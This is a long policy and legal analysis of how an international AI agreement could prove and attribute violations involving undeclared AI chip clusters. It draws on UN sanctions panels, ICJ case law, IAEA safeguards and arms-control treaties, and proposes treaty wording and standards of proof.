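| Turkish arms for Tripoli | Frigates, military aircraft, instructors | Turkey committed violations | Little or no detail on supply chains |
| *Aya 1* | Certificate signed by Libya's prime minister | Libya's government forces committed violations; the Emirates failed to inspect and inform | Libya claimed an exemption |
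| Mortar rounds in Darfur | Export licence for a sale to the Emirates | No public finding against the Emirates | The Emirates denied arming the group |
| Arms for UNITA | Testimony about two presidents | Both had helped to evade sanctions | Both countries denied it |
| *Chong Chon Gang* | State-run ship and an admitted deal | The shipment and the deal were violations | The weapons were going for repair |
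| Seizures off Yemen | No reports of investigations | States in general failed to deter smuggling | No collective answer |

Panels were most willing to say that a state had committed a violation when the evidence involved its own forces or officials. With a warship, a military transport aircraft or an official's authentic signature, a panel does not have to guess whether a private dealer was acting on the state's orders. This explains why the panel could fault the United States over one air-defence system but stopped short of finding that the Emirates had supplied the 240 vehicles on the *Aya 1*.

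Repetition alone was limited evidence of a state's role. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya counted 458 cargo flights between the Emirates and eastern Libya by four airlines registered in Kyrgyzstan, twice the number in the previous period. It found the airlines in violation but did not find that either the Emirates or Kyrgyzstan had supplied arms. A long series of flights makes it harder to believe that officials didn't know, which supports a finding of neglect, but it doesn't show who hired the aircraft.

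Repetition was more damaging when it contradicted a government's explanation. Turkey told the panel that its warships visited the Libyan port of Khums to protect Turkish advisers. This gave the panel a claim to check against the ships' movements, which a refusal to answer would not have done. Crews rotated every two to four weeks, but two and sometimes three warships were always there. The panel decided that the explanation did not fit this pattern and found a violation.

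As shipments grew, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya also became less willing to accept ignorance as an excuse from private companies. In 2020, a Japanese-owned ship delivered more than 600 civilian four-wheel-drive vehicles to Haftar's forces, who could mount guns on them. The panel accepted that the company could not reasonably have known that this would break the embargo, and called it technical non-compliance, but added that the number and destination of the vehicles should have raised suspicion. By 2026, the panel was saying that a typical sea shipment involved at least five commercial parties, each relying on another's reputation or on a contract clause, and that all of them had to make stricter checks.

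The vehicles resemble AI chips more than missiles do. Like chips, they have ordinary civilian uses and travel in commercial containers, and who buys them matters more than what they are. In the 2,048-chip example, the trace ends with a declared buyer in State B, much as the trace of the mortar rounds ended in the Emirates. On that evidence, most of these panels would probably have named the buyer and whoever moved the servers, and asked State B to explain.

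State B's position would worsen if its officials had certified a false destination, or if a second consignment left by the same route after the monitoring body had written to them. For State C, the nearest precedent is the case of Libya's defence ministry. If the ministry in State C claimed the hidden servers as its own to get them released, that claim would link the servers to the government, which the serial numbers could not do.

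## How much proof does a finding against a state need, and who decides?

If State B can't explain how the 2,048 chips left its declared buyer, a monitoring body has to decide whether the trace and the missing explanation are enough for a finding. UN panels of experts make similar decisions without the powers of a court. They cannot compel a witness to testify or a government to produce a document, and no binding rule sets how certain they must be before they accuse a state.

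### The 2006 standards

The Security Council set up a working group on sanctions in 2000, under pressure from its elected members. More than five years of discussion produced no consensus, largely because of the positions of various permanent members, according to Security Council Report's *Sanctions Implementation* (2007). In December 2006, the group finally adopted standards for panels. In outline, they ask a panel to:

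- rely on documents that it has verified and, where possible, on what its own experts saw at the site;
- corroborate other information through independent sources;
- explain in its report how it worked;
- give those it accuses a chance to reply.

In *Resolution 1732 (2006)*, the UN Security Council took note of the standards "with interest" and asked its subsidiary bodies to do the same, but it did not make them binding. Eighteen years later, *A Primer on Subsidiary Bodies of Sanctions Committees* (Kapoor, 2024), a Harvard Law School guide, still described panels' evidentiary standards as ad hoc. Most panels now explain their methods. UN lawyers reportedly advise panels to support each allegation with two independent, verifiable sources, but it is unclear whether panels consistently follow this advice.

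Some experts told a 2015 review that stricter common rules would take away panels' flexibility and independence. Their concern is reasonable when applied to methods, since measuring a missile crater and reading bank records require different procedures. But there seems to be less reason for panels to differ in how certain they must be before accusing a government.

A good rule also achieves little if investigators apply it loosely. The Angola panel of 2000 said it had required direct evidence against political leaders, confirmed by at least two other credible sources. But *Due Process of Law in the Fact-Finding Work* (Ricart, 2008) reports criticism that the panel relied heavily on videotaped interviews with rebel defectors, left more than 15 hours of footage without a full transcript, and did not take up Interpol's offer of an analyst. Two defectors who heard the same story from the same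 commander count as one source, as do an invoice and a packing list written by the same freight forwarder.

A chance to reply is most useful before findings are published. In 2002, a panel on the plunder of Congo's natural resources named about 160 individuals, companies and states. After protests and threats of litigation, the Security Council invited them to respond, and 58 did. As Ricart describes, the panel then removed some names from its lists because it had resolved its concerns with them, but said this did not invalidate its earlier findings. A company could therefore be removed without learning whether the panel still believed the accusation.

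### From "reasonable grounds" to "fully conclusive"

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty banning those weapons, uses a more settled phrase, "reasonable grounds to believe". Its members voted in 2018 to create a team to identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. In April 2020, the team reported reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. UN commissions of inquiry often use the same standard. It requires enough reliable and consistent information for a sensible person to believe the conclusion, but investigators don't have to rule out every alternative.

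The International Court of Justice demands well more than a bare probability. In Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, it required "fully conclusive" evidence both that genocide had occurred and that the acts were attributable to Serbia. For the charge that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide, it required "a high level of certainty" (*Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007*, 2007), which seems slightly less demanding.

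| Body | Standard in its own words or in summary | What it was deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons investigators | "Reasonable grounds to believe" | Who carried out attacks in Syria |
| Congo panel | "A reasonable standard of proof" | Whom to name for plundering resources |
| Yemen panel, 2018 | "A balance of verifiable evidence" | Whether Iran failed to prevent a transfer |
| Angola panel | Direct evidence and two other credible sources | Whether to name political leaders |
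| International Court of Justice | "A high level of certainty" | Whether Serbia failed to prevent genocide |
| International Court of Justice | "Fully conclusive" evidence | Whether genocide occurred and was attributable to Serbia |

The panels' phrases are difficult to rank. A "balance" of evidence suggests that the conclusion is more likely than not. "Reasonable" proof could mean that or something weaker, and the Angola panel's formula counts sources but sets no level of confidence. A government that reads "the evidence indicates" in one report and "the panel is almost certain" in another cannot tell whether the evidence differed or the authors just worded their findings differently. A monitoring body could avoid this by defining three or four degrees of confidence in advance and assigning one to each step of its argument. For the 2,048 chips, it might be certain that they reached State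 B, fairly confident about the route to State C, and unable to say who paid.

Genocide is a much graver charge than hiding a data centre, so a court might accept somewhat less proof in a chip case. It would probably still require more proof that State C's government bought the chips than that its customs service was careless.

The accuser would not have to wait for a smuggler's conviction. The International Court of Justice rejected Serbia's argument that a state can be responsible for genocide only after a court has convicted an individual of it. One reason was that leaders who commit a crime may still control the police, the prosecutors and the courts. If State C's defence ministry had run the smuggling, State C's prosecutors would be unlikely to prove it.

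A careful technical report can also help meet the higher standard later. The International Court of Justice treated the Yugoslavia tribunal's trial findings as highly persuasive, partly because judges had tested the witnesses through cross-examination. It also gave considerable authority to a UN report on the fall of Srebrenica because the report was carefully prepared, drew on a range of sources and was written by independent people. Even if a monitoring body needs only reasonable grounds for its own finding, a court may use its interview records and inspection photographs as evidence years later if they are kept in good order.

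### When silence may count against a state

Investigators who cannot compel evidence often get only a refusal or no reply from the suspected government. They can draw an adverse inference, which is a conclusion against someone for withholding evidence, but international judges do this reluctantly. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain refused to produce certain naval orders, and the International Court of Justice drew no conclusion against it.

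The problem was sharper in the genocide case, where Serbia had blacked out parts of the records of its Supreme Defence Council, the body that directed the army. Bosnia twice asked the Court to obtain unedited copies, and the Court declined. It observed that Bosnia had extensive evidence from other sources, especially the Yugoslavia tribunal, but said it had noted Bosnia's suggestion that it might draw its own conclusions. Bosnia's representative, Sakib Softić, told IWPR that the judges had said they already had enough evidence to decide (*Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?*).

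The Court's vice-president, Awn Shawkat al-Khasawneh, disagreed. In his dissent from the International Court of Justice's judgment (2007), he wrote that the Court should have required the unedited documents and, if Serbia still refused, should have drawn inferences more freely. His view seems stronger, because a government that expects no penalty for redacting documents will redact the most damaging parts. Plenty of evidence about the massacres did not make up for missing evidence about Belgrade's part in them, and the Court went on to reject attribution for lack of proof.

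But silence can also be innocent, as Iran's may have been when the Yemen panel wrote to it. State C might refuse to open a military site because of what else is there. Before a monitoring body counts silence against a state, it should be able to show that:

- the state has the information, or had a duty to keep it;
- the request was specific and allowed enough time to answer;
- the state turned down a reasonable way of protecting its secrets, such as letting one agreed inspector read the file without copying it;
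- other evidence already points in the same direction.

State B's warehouse records would easily meet the first condition if the agreement obliged State B to keep them. If State B then ignored two dated requests for the records of one delivery, the monitoring body could fairly infer that State B had lost control of the chips. The body could not infer that State B's government had sent them to State C, because a government embarrassed by its own carelessness would ignore the requests too.

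Silence also cannot make up for an unclear duty. In PassBlue's *Playing Fair With Sanctions*, Enrico Carisch, a former UN sanctions investigator, calls the Yemen panel's finding against Iran "contrived". He argues that no enforceable norm defines the "necessary measures" states must take to stop arms transfers, and that in 20 years nobody had used that provision to accuse a state of negligence. The lack of precedent is a weak objection, since the duty was binding even if nobody had invoked it. The missing definition is a stronger one, because the panel never said what Iran should have done.

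Carisch proposes that panels adopt their standards of evidence at the start of a mandate, report any evidence that favours the accused, and publish the substance of the accused's reply. The last two steps would let readers judge how much weight to give a refusal to answer.

### What a mistaken accusation costs

A finding can harm a state even if it has no legal force. Kapoor notes that the United States, Sweden, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the European Union suspended aid to Rwanda after a panel accused it in 2012 of breaking an arms embargo. Donors are usually free to stop giving aid, so these governments did not need to prove their case in court. Lawyers call such an unfriendly but lawful step retorsion. If State A suspected State C, it could likewise refuse State C visas or new chip export licences, as long as no treaty entitled State C to them.

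Countermeasures carry more legal risk. A countermeasure is an act, such as suspending a trade treaty, that would normally break international law but is lawful as a response to another state's wrongful act. Under the International Law Commission's articles, an injured state may take countermeasures only against a state that is in fact responsible, and only to induce it to comply with its obligations. They must be proportionate and may not involve force. The injured state must normally first call on the other state to meet its obligations and offer to negotiate.

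The Commission warns that a state relying on its own assessment does so at its own risk. Suppose State A concludes that State C's defence ministry bought the 2,048 chips and suspends tariff concessions it owes State C under a treaty. If the buyer turns out to be a private company that deceived diligent officials, State C may have committed no wrong, and State A has broken the trade treaty even if its belief was honest.

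In an intermediate case, State C did not buy the chips but carelessly let them in. State C has then breached a duty, so State A may take countermeasures, but they must be proportionate to carelessness. A response that would be proportionate to a secret state programme could be unlawful here. It therefore matters to State A whether a monitoring body finds that State C acquired the chips or only that it failed to stop them.

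The Oil Platforms case between Iran and the United States shows the legal risk of using force before proving who was responsible. In April 1988, an American warship struck a mine in the Persian Gulf, and four days later the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms. As evidence that Iran had laid the mine, the United States cited mines moored in the same area whose serial numbers matched those of other Iranian mines. In its 2003 judgment, the International Court of Justice called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". The serial numbers could connect the mines to Iran's stock, but they did not prove that Iran had laid the one that hit the ship. The court held that the United States had not justified the attacks as self-defence, although Iran's claim for compensation failed for a separate reason concerning its trade treaty with the United States.

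One standard of proof cannot suit every response, because the harm done by a mistake depends on the response. Let C be the harm done by acting against an innocent state, and M the harm done by failing to act against a guilty one. If no other harms matter, acting is the better choice when the probability of guilt exceeds C ÷ (C + M). If missing a hidden cluster would be ten times as harmful as a needless inspection, an inspection is worthwhile once that probability passes 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. If bombing an innocent country's data centre would be four times as harmful as missing the cluster, the probability has to exceed 80 per cent.

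The numbers are invented, and governments would argue about them. But the calculation supports a low threshold for asking questions, a higher one for a public finding, and the highest for using force. A larger M lowers every threshold, which is why people who fear AI more will accept weaker evidence.

### Investigators report, governments vote

Technical experts can say what the evidence shows, but governments decide whether to impose a penalty. The chemical weapons treaty keeps the two jobs fairly separate. The team that investigated the Ltamenah attacks said it had no authority to make final findings of non-compliance. Its report went to the treaty organisation's 41-member Executive Council, which can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, or 28 votes.

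In July 2020, 29 members voted to condemn Syria's use of chemical weapons and to demand that it declare its remaining stocks within 90 days. Russia, China and Iran voted against the decision but could not block it. When Syria did not comply, the full membership suspended its voting rights in April 2021 by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions.

UN panels have no comparable protection from the powerful states they investigate. Neither a sanctions committee nor a single government can order a panel to change its report, but Kapoor cites a specialist who calls pressure on panels "common", particularly from the Security Council's permanent members. Any Council member can object to an expert's appointment without giving reasons, and some have delayed reports that accused them or their partners. An expert whose country is under investigation may stand aside but does not have to.

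NK News' *UN Panel of Experts*, based on interviews with former members of the North Korea panel, describes disputes that led to evidence being dropped from reports, resistance to investigating some alleged breaches, and pressure to shorten the reports. Under an informal understanding from 2009, the panel's eight experts always included one from each permanent member of the Security Council. This gave the five powers some confidence in the panel, but it also meant that people they had approved helped draft its findings.

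A permanent member can also end an investigation. In August 2023, the Council rejected Russia's proposal to keep sanctions on Mali but dissolve the panel monitoring them. Russia, which reportedly had military operations in Mali, then vetoed the renewal of the sanctions. On 28 March 2024, it vetoed the renewal of the North Korea panel, with thirteen members voting in favour and China abstaining. That panel had been examining reports that North Korea was sending weapons to Russia for its war in Ukraine.

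Russia argued that the sanctions were outdated and wanted them to have an expiry date. Its veto left them in force but removed the panel of experts that checked compliance. Shortly before the panel's mandate ended on 30 April, three of its investigators reported that debris from a missile that hit Kharkiv in January came from a North Korean Hwasong-11. They could not independently establish who had fired the missile or from where.

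In October 2024, eleven countries created a replacement outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its members are the United States, South Korea, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In its first report, in May 2025, the team said that Russian ships had carried as many as nine million rounds of artillery and rocket ammunition from North Korea in 2024.

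Russia can't veto this team, and its members can pool intelligence they might have hesitated to give a panel with Russian and Chinese experts. But the eleven members are the United States and ten of its close partners, and Russia and North Korea reject the team as illegitimate. Its reports may well be accurate, but they are unlikely to persuade governments that already distrust American evidence, and persuading such governments was one purpose of the UN panel. If an AI monitoring body collapsed as the UN panel did, the United States and its allies could keep tracing chips, but China would probably treat the results as an American accusation.

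### A finding that needs the accused state's vote

The draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues gives the final decision to an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China. Under Article XI, a party that suspects another of a violation notifies it, and the accused party must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and clarify within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the accuser can go to the Council, which may ask the monitoring body to gather documents and hold closed technical sessions. If the Council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

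Article III requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions of the Executive Council. The draft does not define the word, but determining that a party broke the agreement very probably qualifies. If so, China and the United States could each block a finding against itself. State C has no seat and could not, but either power could block the finding to protect it. Any state that later joins the Council could also block findings.

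The monitoring body has little independence from these two governments. They appoint and can recall its director-general, and each can veto its decisions. The draft does not settle whether a factual report counts as a "decision", or whether the monitoring body may publish such a report if a Council member objects.

One argument for the design is that neither power is likely to join an agreement that lets others find against it. A veto by one power would also not keep the evidence from the other. Article X requires the monitoring body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both Washington and Beijing, and each runs its own verification effort. The United States could therefore reach its own conclusion about a Chinese data centre even if China blocked the official one. The other parties would be worse off, because they would have to choose between an American and a Chinese account with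 no independent report to compare them with.

Inspections have the same problem. Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections, which a party can request at a suspected site, on the chemical weapons treaty, but reverse its voting rule. Under that treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote. The draft requires consensus before an inspection can begin, so either China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory.

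A modest change would let the United States and China keep their veto over penalties without letting them block the monitoring body's findings. The body would send its report, with the accused state's reply, to every party before the Council voted, so any government that used its veto would do so after everyone had read the evidence. The two powers might resist even that, but it would be a much smaller concession than accepting punishment by majority vote.

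### Force on "credible evidence"

Article XII of the draft instead lets each party judge for itself. If there is "credible evidence" that a state "or other actor" is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to, any party may take Protective Actions. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The party does not need a prior finding by the Council or the monitoring body. It also does not need to attribute the activity to a government, because the article covers private actors and states outside the agreement.

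Article II would also make it easier to supply evidence about purpose, because unauthorised AI development that exceeds the training limits "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence. If State A had credible evidence that the owners of the 2,048 chips had trained a model using more than 10²⁴ operations, it would not have to show what they wanted the model for.

Article XII requires Protective Actions to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and except in emergencies other steps such as sanctions must come first. The acting state must publicly explain what it is targeting and when it will stop. But the draft sets no standard for how strong "credible" evidence must be. Article X uses almost the same phrase, allowing a challenge inspection on "credible information". That inspection would need the Council's unanimous approval, but a state could launch an airstrike without anyone's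 approval. As the draft is worded, a state that failed to get an inspection could decide that it had exhausted the alternatives and attack.

Scher and colleagues accept weak proof because they think the danger is extreme. They compare a state outside the agreement creating even one superintelligence to a mass thermonuclear exchange. If they are right, M in the earlier calculation is enormous, and even a small probability would justify drastic action. But the draft deliberately sets its limits low. By its own figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the level at which the draft prohibits training. Many violations would therefore involve models no larger than those companies had released by 2025, and missing one would usually do far less harm. A better rule would tie the required proof to the size and stage of the suspected project.

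The legal basis for force is also doubtful. Countermeasures may not involve force, so the draft relies on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article allows self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and many governments reject the use of force against a threat that is not yet imminent. Parties to the agreement would promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression, but that promise would not bind a state that never joined. If State A bombed a data centre in such a state and the chips turned out to be running weather forecasts, that state could claim to be the victim of an unlawful attack.

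For parties, Article XII requires the Executive Council to review each Protective Action afterward and allows it to respond if the action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted. That decision also appears to require consensus, so if the United States or China struck the wrong building, it could veto the finding against itself.

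## How should an AI agreement word a state's duty over chips?

The wording of a state's promise determines what a monitoring body has to prove. If State C promised only that its own government would not acquire undeclared chips, the 2,048 chips in a private data centre are very little evidence of a breach. The inspectors' photographs and serial numbers may be enough to prove a breach if State C instead promised that no such data centre would exist on its territory.

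### Four ways to write the promise

Drafters have four basic designs to choose from, and treaties often mix them.

| Design | Sample wording | What an accuser must prove about State C | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on the state's own conduct | "No party shall acquire or operate undeclared chips" | A state body, or someone acting for the state, bought or ran the chips | Governments can work through proxies |
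| Due diligence | "Each party shall take reasonable steps to prevent undeclared clusters" | State C made less effort than it reasonably should have | Officials may avoid finding out |
| Obligation of result | "No undeclared cluster shall exist on a party's territory" | The cluster exists | It condemns a state that smugglers deceived |
| Rebuttable presumption | "If a cluster is found, the party has failed in its duty unless it proves reasonable steps" | The cluster exists; State C must then prove its efforts | An honest state may have poor records |

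The choice of wording matters most for a state that neither bought the chips nor directed anyone else to. A government that did either would breach all four versions of the duty. One that knowingly tolerated the trade, or carelessly missed it, would breach all but the ban on its own conduct. A government that smugglers deceived despite its reasonable efforts would breach the obligation of result. It would also be found in breach under the presumption if it could no longer produce the inspection logs that proved those efforts.

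Article I of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues combines several kinds of duty. Each party "does not develop" superintelligence, which restricts its own conduct. It also "prohibits and prevents" such development within its borders, and does not "engage in or permit" activities that materially advance toward it. A tribunal would probably treat "prevents" as a duty of effort, as the International Court of Justice did with the duty to prevent genocide. "Permit" is harder to interpret. Officials can permit smuggling by knowing about it and doing nothing, but it would be odd to say they permitted something they had never heard of.

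### Does "ensures" require effort or an outcome?

Under the first paragraph of Article V, which contains the duties over chips, each party "ensures" that all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents within its jurisdiction are in declared facilities. In ordinary English that is a promise about the outcome, and State C has broken it. But the Seabed Disputes Chamber read the same word as a duty to make the best possible efforts, and State C's lawyers would cite that opinion in its defense.

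State A could make a good case that "ensure" requires more than effort. The second paragraph of Article V uses "reasonable efforts" for monitoring sales of smaller quantities of chips, so the drafters knew how to require only effort when they wanted to. Other treaties also add words to soften "ensure". Article 3 of *The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, for example, requires states to take appropriate steps to "ensure as far as practicable" the protection of material in transport. The draft's purpose also supports State A's reading, since Scher and colleagues argue that nobody anywhere can be allowed to create superintelligence even once.

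The outcome reading seems better, but a tribunal could rule for either reading, and governments should not have to wait for a judgment to learn what they signed. Adding the sentence "A party breaches this paragraph if an undeclared cluster exists, whatever efforts the party made" would settle the question. If negotiators would refuse to sign that sentence, they want a duty of effort and should write that into the agreement instead.

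The two paragraphs also conflict when loose chips become a cluster. Suppose a trader in State C buys 256 servers from 256 small owners and assembles them in one hall. Under the first paragraph, State C has failed to keep a cluster in a declared facility. Under the second, it can answer that the agreement required only reasonable efforts to watch small sales, and that it made them. The draft does not specify which paragraph prevails.

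The smugglers could instead keep the servers apart. Two servers hold 16 H100s, the most the limit allows, so 128 sites with two servers each would look lawful. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that advances in distributed training could allow several data centres to act as one. The draft covers this case by counting chips as a single cluster if they are networked to perform workloads together. But inspectors would then have to prove the connection between the sites, which is harder than counting machines in a hall.

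The definition of a cluster causes a different problem for transit states, because it includes chips that are merely in the same place, even if they are switched off. The 256 crated servers in State D's airport warehouse would therefore be an undeclared cluster. If "ensures" requires an outcome, State D would breach the agreement as soon as the cargo was unloaded, even if forged papers hid what was in the crates. Under the standard nuclear safeguards agreement, a state is not responsible for nuclear material merely because the material is passing through its territory. An AI agreement needs a similar exception.

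Article V is also too narrow because it covers only clusters "within their jurisdiction". State C's defence ministry might evade it by renting a hall in a country outside the agreement and filling it with chips through a shell company. Nuclear safeguards extend to activities under a state's "jurisdiction or control anywhere", and the draft should use the same wording.

### Registers, notices and sales

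Each party must submit a register of its clusters within 120 days after the agreement enters into force and provide an "updated and accurate" version at least every 90 days. Because the government files the register, an accuser does not have to attribute a private smuggler's conduct to the state. If State C's register omits a cluster of 2,048 chips, the incomplete declaration is State C's own act, even if the officials who filed it believed it was true.

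Ninety days is a long interval between updates for chips. If the declared buyer in State B lost the servers the day after an update, those servers could perform nearly 16 times the prohibited amount of training before the next update was due. State B could keep listing the chips, which would make its register inaccurate, or remove them, which would reveal the loss but would not oblige it under Article V to explain where they had gone. The draft also requires serial numbers or other identifiers only "where available", which is a serious weakness in a system that relies on tracing.

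Parties must give the monitoring body 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, and the body must approve the transfer before it goes ahead. For an international transfer, the sending and receiving states coordinate with the body on routing, custody and receipt. This would produce a record of each lawful handover, so a missing record would show that nobody had authorised the servers' move from State B to State C. It would not show that State B's government knew about the move, and without knowing, the government could not have given notice.

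Read literally, the notice rule applies even to the sale of a single chip. But Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that they chose not to require registration of every sale of loose chips, because they expect few such chips to be unaccounted for once states have catalogued the clusters. The rule needs a minimum size, or parties will break it thousands of times a day and inspectors will learn to ignore the breaches.

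Article VI has a larger gap. It provides that "No Party sells or transfers AI chips" unless the monitoring body authorises and tracks the sale, but the parties are states, and private companies sell nearly all the chips. A tribunal might well extend the rule to private sales, because the rule would otherwise achieve little, but State B could reasonably argue that a reseller is not a party. The draft's article on training avoids this problem by barring a party both from exceeding the limits itself and from acting to "permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so, and Article VI should use the same wording.

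| Clause in the draft | What the 2,048 undeclared chips would prove |
|---|---|
| Article I, ban on developing superintelligence | Nothing about State C's government without evidence that it was involved |
| Article V(1), "ensures" | A breach by State C if the duty concerns the outcome; otherwise a reason to examine its controls |
| Article V(2), "reasonable efforts" | No breach without evidence about how State C monitored sales |
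| Article V(5), accurate register | State C's register is incomplete, and State B's is wrong if it still lists the chips |
| Article V(6), notice and approval | The move was unauthorised, but State B may not have known of it |
| Article VI(4), sales and transfers | No breach by either state on a literal reading, if private traders made the sale |

The draft also covers the possibility that State B's buyer might claim to have scrapped the servers. Broken or surplus chips count as working chips until the monitoring body has coordinated certification of their destruction, so without a certificate, State B must still account for them.

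### How nuclear inspectors avoid having to prove intent

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has run a system of state declarations for more than half a century. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept its safeguards (accounting and inspection) on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. Each government also keeps its own accounts to police private holders, and the agency checks the government. Experts the IAEA convened in Tokyo in 1973 described the national system as directed against diversion by "operators, individuals or groups within its jurisdiction".

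The agency's 35-state Board of Governors can report a state to the Security Council without proving that it diverted uranium to a bomb. It is enough that inspectors are "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". *IAEA safeguards* (Carlson, 2022) explains that the negotiators of the standard agreement thought proof of diversion would rarely be attainable. Carlson writes that when a state fails to declare material, the starting presumption is that the omission may be part of a plan to divert it, and the state has to satisfy the agency that it is not. But the Board must give the state every reasonable opportunity to respond, and Carlson adds that it can't infer diversion merely from not knowing what the material was for.

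The Board applied this test to Iran on 12 June 2025, though it postponed reporting Iran to the Security Council. Inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at undeclared locations, and Iran had not credibly explained them. The agency could not determine whether the missing material had been used up, mixed with declared stocks or kept outside safeguards. In the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 constituted non-compliance. It separately found that the agency could not verify that no material had been diverted. It did not find that Iran had diverted material to a weapon, and neither finding required proof of what Iranian leaders intended.

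The Board had passed five earlier resolutions calling on Iran to cooperate, so Iran had little reason to be surprised. Still, DW reported that Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, 11 members abstained and two did not vote, which leaves 19 in favour.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day. Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, cites reports that Israel timed its strikes to the resolution and used it as a justification for war. She stresses that a non-compliance finding does not confirm a secret weapons programme, and that the term has no agreed definition. If an AI monitoring body borrowed this design, a state could use its findings to justify an attack in the same way. The agreement should therefore define non-compliance, and each finding should state what the body did and did not establish.

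South Korea was treated more gently. In 2000, scientists at its state atomic research institute used lasers to enrich 0.2 grams of uranium to an average of 10 per cent. According to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures*, the institute did not tell the science ministry until June 2004. The ministry had not reported the experiment to the agency because it did not know about it, and this failure to report put South Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement.

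South Korea maintained that high-level officials had not known about the experiments, according to the Arms Control Association. A diplomat quoted in Dawn's *South Korea made near bomb-grade uranium* said the institute's president had authorised them. In November 2004, the IAEA Board called the failure to report a serious concern (IAEA, 2004). But it noted that the quantities were small and that there was no sign the experiments had continued, welcomed South Korea's corrective actions, and made no finding of non-compliance.

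This case is often useful to governments that plead ignorance, though less than it seems, because the people who may have deceived the ministry worked for a state institute. The experiments were probably South Korea's own act under the rules of attribution. The Board was lenient about the label it applied and the consequences, but it left no doubt that South Korea had failed in its duty to report.

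Such discretion lets an agency combine a strict duty with a mild response, but it also exposes the agency to charges of favouritism. Iran, for example, has accused the IAEA of double standards. Publishing the factors that guide its response would help an AI monitoring body answer such charges. The factors could include the number of chips, what they were used for, whether the state disclosed them and how quickly it corrected the failure.

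The nuclear presumption applies only partly to chips. Carlson thinks discovering an undeclared enrichment plant would make the presumption of diversion compelling. Few private investors would build such a plant, but they could afford the hidden cluster of H100s and might want it for ordinary commercial work. The cluster's existence therefore supports a presumption that State C's controls failed, but not that its government wanted the chips.

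### Satellites, terrorists and arms dealers

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 goes furthest in making states answer for private companies. Article VI makes states internationally responsible for "national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a private body carries them out. States must also authorise private activities and supervise them continuously. Lawyers disagree about whether this makes a company's conduct the state's own act or only creates a strict duty to supervise.

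Even so, private companies have evaded supervision. In January 2018, the American start-up Swarm Technologies had four small satellites launched on an Indian rocket after the US communications regulator had refused permission. The company later paid $900,000 in a settlement with the regulator. The United States had a licensing system and used it, but the satellites still reached orbit, and the United States remained responsible for them.

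This rule is workable in space because rockets are easy to see and launches are few. An AI agreement could copy it for the largest data centres, which governments can hardly overlook. If the rule covered every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, State C would be answerable for machines that fit in a garage. It would also be unclear whose "national activity" a hidden cluster was if its owner came from State B, its operator came from State D and it was housed in State C.

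Security Council resolution 1540 relies instead on domestic law. It was adopted in April 2004 to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state actors, and it forbids states to support such actors in acquiring them. It also requires every state to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective" laws against such acquisition, and to establish controls over related materials, including accounting, physical protection, border checks and export controls. A state with no export law is therefore in breach even if nobody has smuggled anything through it.

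A chip agreement that copied this approach would have to be more precise, because the resolution does not define "appropriate effective". The committee that oversees the resolution collects reports and helps arrange assistance but does not investigate alleged violations, so a government can pass a good law, report it and never enforce it.

Article 11 of the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty divides the work of preventing and addressing diversion among the states along a shipment's route (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Arms Trade Treaty*, 2015). Every state involved in a transfer "shall take measures to prevent" diversion. The exporting state must assess the risk beforehand and consider ways to reduce it. Importing, transit and exporting states must cooperate and exchange information "where appropriate and feasible". A state that detects a diversion must take appropriate measures, which may include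 warning other states and opening an investigation.

These are duties of effort, and their qualifications leave governments wide discretion. Their advantage is that they continue after delivery. Marsh (2019), in *Preventing Diversion*, argues that the treaty covers diversion both during and after a transfer. In the chip example, the servers disappeared only after the declared buyer had received them.

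The treaty's rules on records would work poorly for chips. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office text requires exporting states to keep records for at least ten years, but only encourages importing and transit states to record what they receive or let through. For the 2,048 chips, these rules would require the documents from State A, which investigators already have, but not the missing ones from State B.

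### Deceived states and states that look away

A strict duty encourages governments to police their territory, but it can also encourage them to hide what they find. Suppose State C's own police discover the data centre before the inspectors do. Under an obligation of result, reporting the data centre would mean admitting a breach, but if State C says nothing and moves the machines, it may avoid being held responsible.

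The agreement has to set penalties so that a government does better by reporting a cluster than by concealing it. Let D be the penalty for a cluster that the state discloses, S the penalty for one that it conceals, and p the chance that inspectors find a concealed cluster. A government that cares only about penalties will report if D is smaller than p × S. If inspectors would find one concealed cluster in five, the penalty for concealment must be more than five times the penalty for disclosure. Setting D close to zero for a prompt and complete report is easier than making S very large.

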